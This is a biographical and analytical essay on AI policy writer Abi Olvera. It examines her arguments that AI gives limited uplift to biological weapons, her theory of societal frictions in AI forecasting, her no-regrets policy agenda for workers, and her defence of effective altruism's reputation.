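By April 2026 Olvera was Research Director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a San Francisco think tank. Rachel Weinberg, Steve Newman and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded it in 2025, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025). Newman had co-founded Writely, which became Google Docs.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI tries to get people who disagree about AI to talk to one another. It runs a conference, The Curve, for AI companies, policymakers and researchers, and publishes a newsletter, Second Thoughts, that explains their disagreements to a general audience. The institute lists four subjects: the speed of AI progress, its economic effects, its effects on democracy, and ways to spread its benefits. Its mission statement begins with the prediction that AI will transform the world "at an unprecedented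 pace". Olvera is more interested in what slows new technology down, and Reletter's copy of her Second Thoughts author profile includes the words "Views my own".

### Other roles

Olvera sits on the board of MATS, though its undated biography of her doesn't give the year she joined. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, also mentions a board role in "AI-enabled reasoning tools" without naming the organisation.

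DC Abundance, the network Olvera founded, has 500 people, according to her profile at the Roots of Progress Institute. The network belongs to the abundance movement, which aims to remove the rules and bottlenecks that keep goods such as housing and health care scarce. Olvera is a fellow of the institute, which trains writers on technology and progress. Her profile links to an essay from October 2026, so it was updated that month or later. She has also won a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, but her biographies don't give the grant's date or purpose.

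Olvera has written about AI in her newsletter, Positive Sum, since at least July 2025. In one of the first essays, she asked AI researchers to study "societal frictions", her term for the bureaucratic, physical and institutional barriers that affect how AI spreads. Most of her later writing on AI applies this idea to particular subjects, such as biological weapons.

### Why biological attacks are rare

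Many people who worry about advanced AI fear it could help someone make a biological weapon. Olvera examined this fear in a four-part series for Second Thoughts, begun by the end of April 2026, and in a Positive Sum essay of 20 July, "Why AI-assisted bioweapons won't kill us all".

She interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, "dozens" of them according to the July essay. She chose practitioners because she thinks the people who understand the risk best work in laboratories, government agencies and national security, and rarely write about it in public. Advocacy and policy organisations write about it instead, and she believes their incentives push them to emphasise worst cases. She doesn't explain in the first two articles how she found her interviewees or what she asked them. Most of them are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many agreed on each point.

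Olvera begins *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* by arguing that people who want to cause harm usually pick the weapon most likely to achieve their aim. A virus is a poor choice for almost any aim, because an attacker cannot control when or where it spreads and cannot vaccinate their own side without revealing the plan. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable.

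Biological weapons are also hard to make. AI helps with some of the work, such as understanding research papers and planning, but it gives similar help to people planning bombings or cyberattacks. Olvera concludes that AI doesn't yet significantly change the calculation for someone who wants to cause harm. Her view fits the historical record, in which she counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

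The weakest part of this argument is the inference that, because AI helps every attacker, their choice of weapon will stay the same. Biological weapons require more expertise than bombs, so AI that supplies expertise could help their makers more. The argument about control also doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, since uncontrolled spread would serve that aim. Olvera accepts that the calculation could change. She suggests that economic upheaval could produce more people with such motives, and that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill they would need.

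### Skills that are hard to write down

The second article, *Tacit Knowledge*, explains why instructions alone are not enough. Olvera uses the title phrase for skills that people learn through practice and mentorship and can't easily put into words. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery. Published instructions have existed for decades, and AI makes them easier to find, but a beginner can follow them exactly and fail without knowing why.

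Her main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult tried to spread anthrax from a rooftop but harmed nobody because it had made several mistakes. The case is good evidence that money and qualifications are not enough for a successful biological attack. But it also shows that a group may pursue a biological weapon even when other weapons are more practical, which the first article makes seem unlikely.

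A reader who had worked with DNA said the article slightly exaggerated the laboratory skill required, and that most of the work needs only basic coordination and first-year university knowledge. The reader also thought Aum Shinrikyo had been unusually incompetent, and pointed to a more methodical group that had carried out a relatively successful attack in 1984. That attack, which Olvera includes in her count, killed nobody, so it is weak evidence that a group could cause mass deaths. The point about incompetence is stronger, because one group's failure is a poor guide to what a more competent group could do.

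Olvera's own experts disagreed widely about how many people have the necessary skills and access. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in American universities, and thought including the private sector could multiply this by 1.5 to three. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

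Sharkey's full range is therefore roughly 9,000 to 30,000, at least a hundred times Montague's. Olvera used the higher figure, a cautious choice that works against her conclusion. But the gap shows how uncertain the size of the barrier is, even among people who agree it exists.

Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually weaken this barrier by making such skills easier to transfer. She therefore wants AI companies and researchers to test whether AI helps people carry out real laboratory work. Most current tests measure textbook knowledge, so they could overstate the danger today and later fail to detect when it becomes real.

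### Evidence for and against

One experiment has since done roughly what she asked for, comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Of those with the model, 5.2% completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source. The results support Olvera's argument, but so few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with the model did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and newer models might help more.

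*How to solve AI biosecurity* describes an earlier demonstration, in spring 2023, when Rocco Casagrande took a box of test tubes to the White House to show officials that a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic. Because Casagrande is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, the demonstration shows that AI could supply information to an expert, but not that a beginner could have used it.

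Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes perhaps the strongest case against Olvera's view. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discusses the end of the "tacit knowledge" barrier and warns that AI could help even a state such as Russia build worse weapons than any seen before. He is concerned partly because in 2025 scientists used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the viruses worked.

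The scientists in that experiment already had the skills that Olvera describes, so it provides little evidence about untrained individuals. But it seriously weakens the skills barrier as a general reassurance, because governments can hire experienced scientists. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, a British biosecurity specialist, who also think the field concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". The subtitle of Olvera's July essay is also about lone wolves. Viruses are hard to control, as she points out, which gives governments a reason not to use them, but that is a weaker guarantee than a lack of ability.

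A small chance of an attack could also matter a great deal. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scenario in which AI enables a further 10% of science and technology graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

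Olvera's interviews are a reason to doubt that AI will soon give so many graduates this ability, but even a one-in-ten chance of it would mean an expected 1,200 extra deaths a year. An epidemic that killed 1.4 million people would be a catastrophe, yet still consistent with the title of her July essay, which says only that such weapons won't kill everyone.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* drew on conversations with more than a dozen biosecurity experts and found no consensus on how AI would affect their field. It printed 11 of their answers separately, so readers can see where they disagree. Olvera combines her interviews into one argument, which is easier to follow but makes practitioners seem more united than they may be. David Manheim, who commented on drafts of her series, supports her starting point. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he told the news site Transformer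 that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism.

In autumn 2026 several specialists argued for acting before the evidence is complete. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for building several layers of defence while there is still time. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wanted governments to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger action, and not to rely only on voluntary safeguards.

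Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that some people want such help, but not that they planned an attack or could have carried one out. Agreeing on warning signs would fit Olvera's position, since she says the danger is limited today but could grow.

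### Why AI forecasts go wrong

In "What Decides How Much AI Changes the World", published on 24 September 2026, Olvera blames incentive systems and entrenched interests for repeated errors in AI forecasts. Her reasoning, according to her profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, is that most policy fights involve trade-offs and the better organised side usually wins. In many states, for example, existing health clinics can veto new ones. She thinks forecasts about new technology are both "too rosy and too dire" because people overlook such frictions.

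Suppose AI made it possible to run a clinic at half the usual cost. If existing clinics could stop the new one from opening, they would prevent both the cheap health care for everyone that an optimist might predict and the mass unemployment among clinic staff that a pessimist might predict.

The law may also lead companies to get less use out of AI agents than the technology would allow. In August 2025 Olvera pointed out that people often email researchers for a copy of a paywalled paper without thinking about it. The same request becomes a legal risk when an AI agent makes it.

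She also spoke on "Better AI Forecasts Beyond Catastrophism" at a 2026 Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, and wrote "The optimism gap that's shaping AI policy" for Existential Hope, a website about positive futures. The gap is probably the one she described in Positive Sum in January. According to Olvera, 57% of Americans think AI is risky, but they are optimistic when asked how it will affect them personally. She suggests the same may be true of crime, which people often think is terrible nationally but fine in their own neighbourhood.

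The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Crime statistics can show whether the national fear is exaggerated, but nobody has such records for the future effects of AI. People can also reasonably feel safe themselves while worrying about the country. Someone with a secure job may expect AI to make their own work easier and leave many others unemployed.

Her claim about forecasts should distinguish what AI can do from how much it changes society. Forecasts of capability have sometimes been too cautious. Three months after publishing its model for forecasting AI progress, the AI Futures Project moved its predictions earlier. One of its forecasters had expected AI to be able to automate coding in late 2029. Entrenched interests don't explain this kind of error, since they affect how people use a technology much more than how quickly it improves.

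Effects on society have often come more slowly. The US economy was still strong and unemployment low in 2026, which according to Brookings helps explain why the economic effects of AI were barely on the policy agenda before that year. Olvera's theory would predict this, although AI might also have been too weak to replace many workers until recently.

Anthropic's Mythos model is a more complicated case. In spring 2026 the company judged it too capable at cybersecurity to release publicly, and let a small group of partners use it to fix weaknesses in important software. As Olvera's theory would suggest, the model's effect depended on an institution's decision as well as on what the model could do. But that institution was the company that built the model, and another company might have released it. The partners could also start using it immediately, so important software could become safer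 without the long delays Olvera describes elsewhere.

Frictions therefore matter most in health care, housing and law, where an outsider needs permission to compete, and much less in software and AI research, where a company can use its own systems as soon as they work. To improve forecasts, the theory must also predict which barriers will hold and for how long, because otherwise it can be made to fit any delay after the fact.

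### Workers and low-income people

Because AI's effect on jobs is uncertain, Olvera looks for "no-regrets" policies, which would be worth having whether AI replaces many workers, few or none. On 3 September 2026 Olvera published "A No-Regrets AI Agenda for Workers and Low-Income People", a list of thirteen such measures to make Americans' lives more resilient.

Others were working on the same problem. In May, *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) had proposed ways to prepare for a labour shock, while acknowledging that the effect on jobs was far from clear. In June, according to Brookings, The Washington Post published five ideas for surviving a possible "AI jobs apocalypse".

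The no-regrets approach has a clear political advantage, because people who disagree about AI can support the same law. For example, one of Olvera's summer essays describes a city that allowed daycares on just 4% of its land. Relaxing that rule would help parents whether or not AI took their jobs. But the approach favours measures that help somewhat in every future over those that matter enormously in one. A large emergency income programme might be unnecessary if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, but essential if it doesn't. A complete plan would need some policies like that too.

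*Abi Olvera on the Case for AI Optimism*, a podcast episode of 30 April 2026, covers whether AI is growing exponentially and how Olvera's working-class background has affected her views on AI. In her essays, she writes that at 18 she came across a list of universities that offered full scholarships, and that it changed her life. She argues that people often miss life-changing information because nobody brings it to them.

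This helps explain Olvera's opposition to a New York bill aimed at chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. In June she argued that the bill would make almost any useful answer in a regulated field a legal liability, which would hurt people who can't afford a professional. Her comparison is the right one for someone who would otherwise get no advice. But bad legal or medical advice can also do the most damage to people who can't afford to fix the harm, so her argument depends on how accurate the chatbots are.

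In May, Olvera wrote that the poorest fifth of American families spend 38% of their income on a car, and that the self-driving taxi company Waymo could help. Rides would have to become cheap enough to replace a car, and in August she argued that a rideshare debate on behalf of the poor would be about prices. Cheap self-driving taxis would also threaten the income of low-income people who drive for a living.

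### The reputation of effective altruism

On 8 October 2026 Olvera published "Effective Altruism is about asking questions. It's being judged by its loudest minority", returning to the movement she had addressed in her 2022 essay on diplomacy. She contrasts the movement's record of paying for mosquito nets and affordable housing with its present reputation for predicting that AI will wipe out humanity. She writes that many members don't hold that view, even among those who work on AI safety.

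Her central claim is plausible, and her own career is an example. She compiled a database of AI policy ideas partly for people working on existential risk, and later argued that one of the best-known AI dangers was smaller than many of them feared. But a person can expect humanity to survive and still think the chance of extinction is high enough to make AI the most important problem. Most people would find even a 5% chance alarming. Finding out how far the movement's reputation is wrong would require surveying members on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much of the movement's money they would spend on preventing it.
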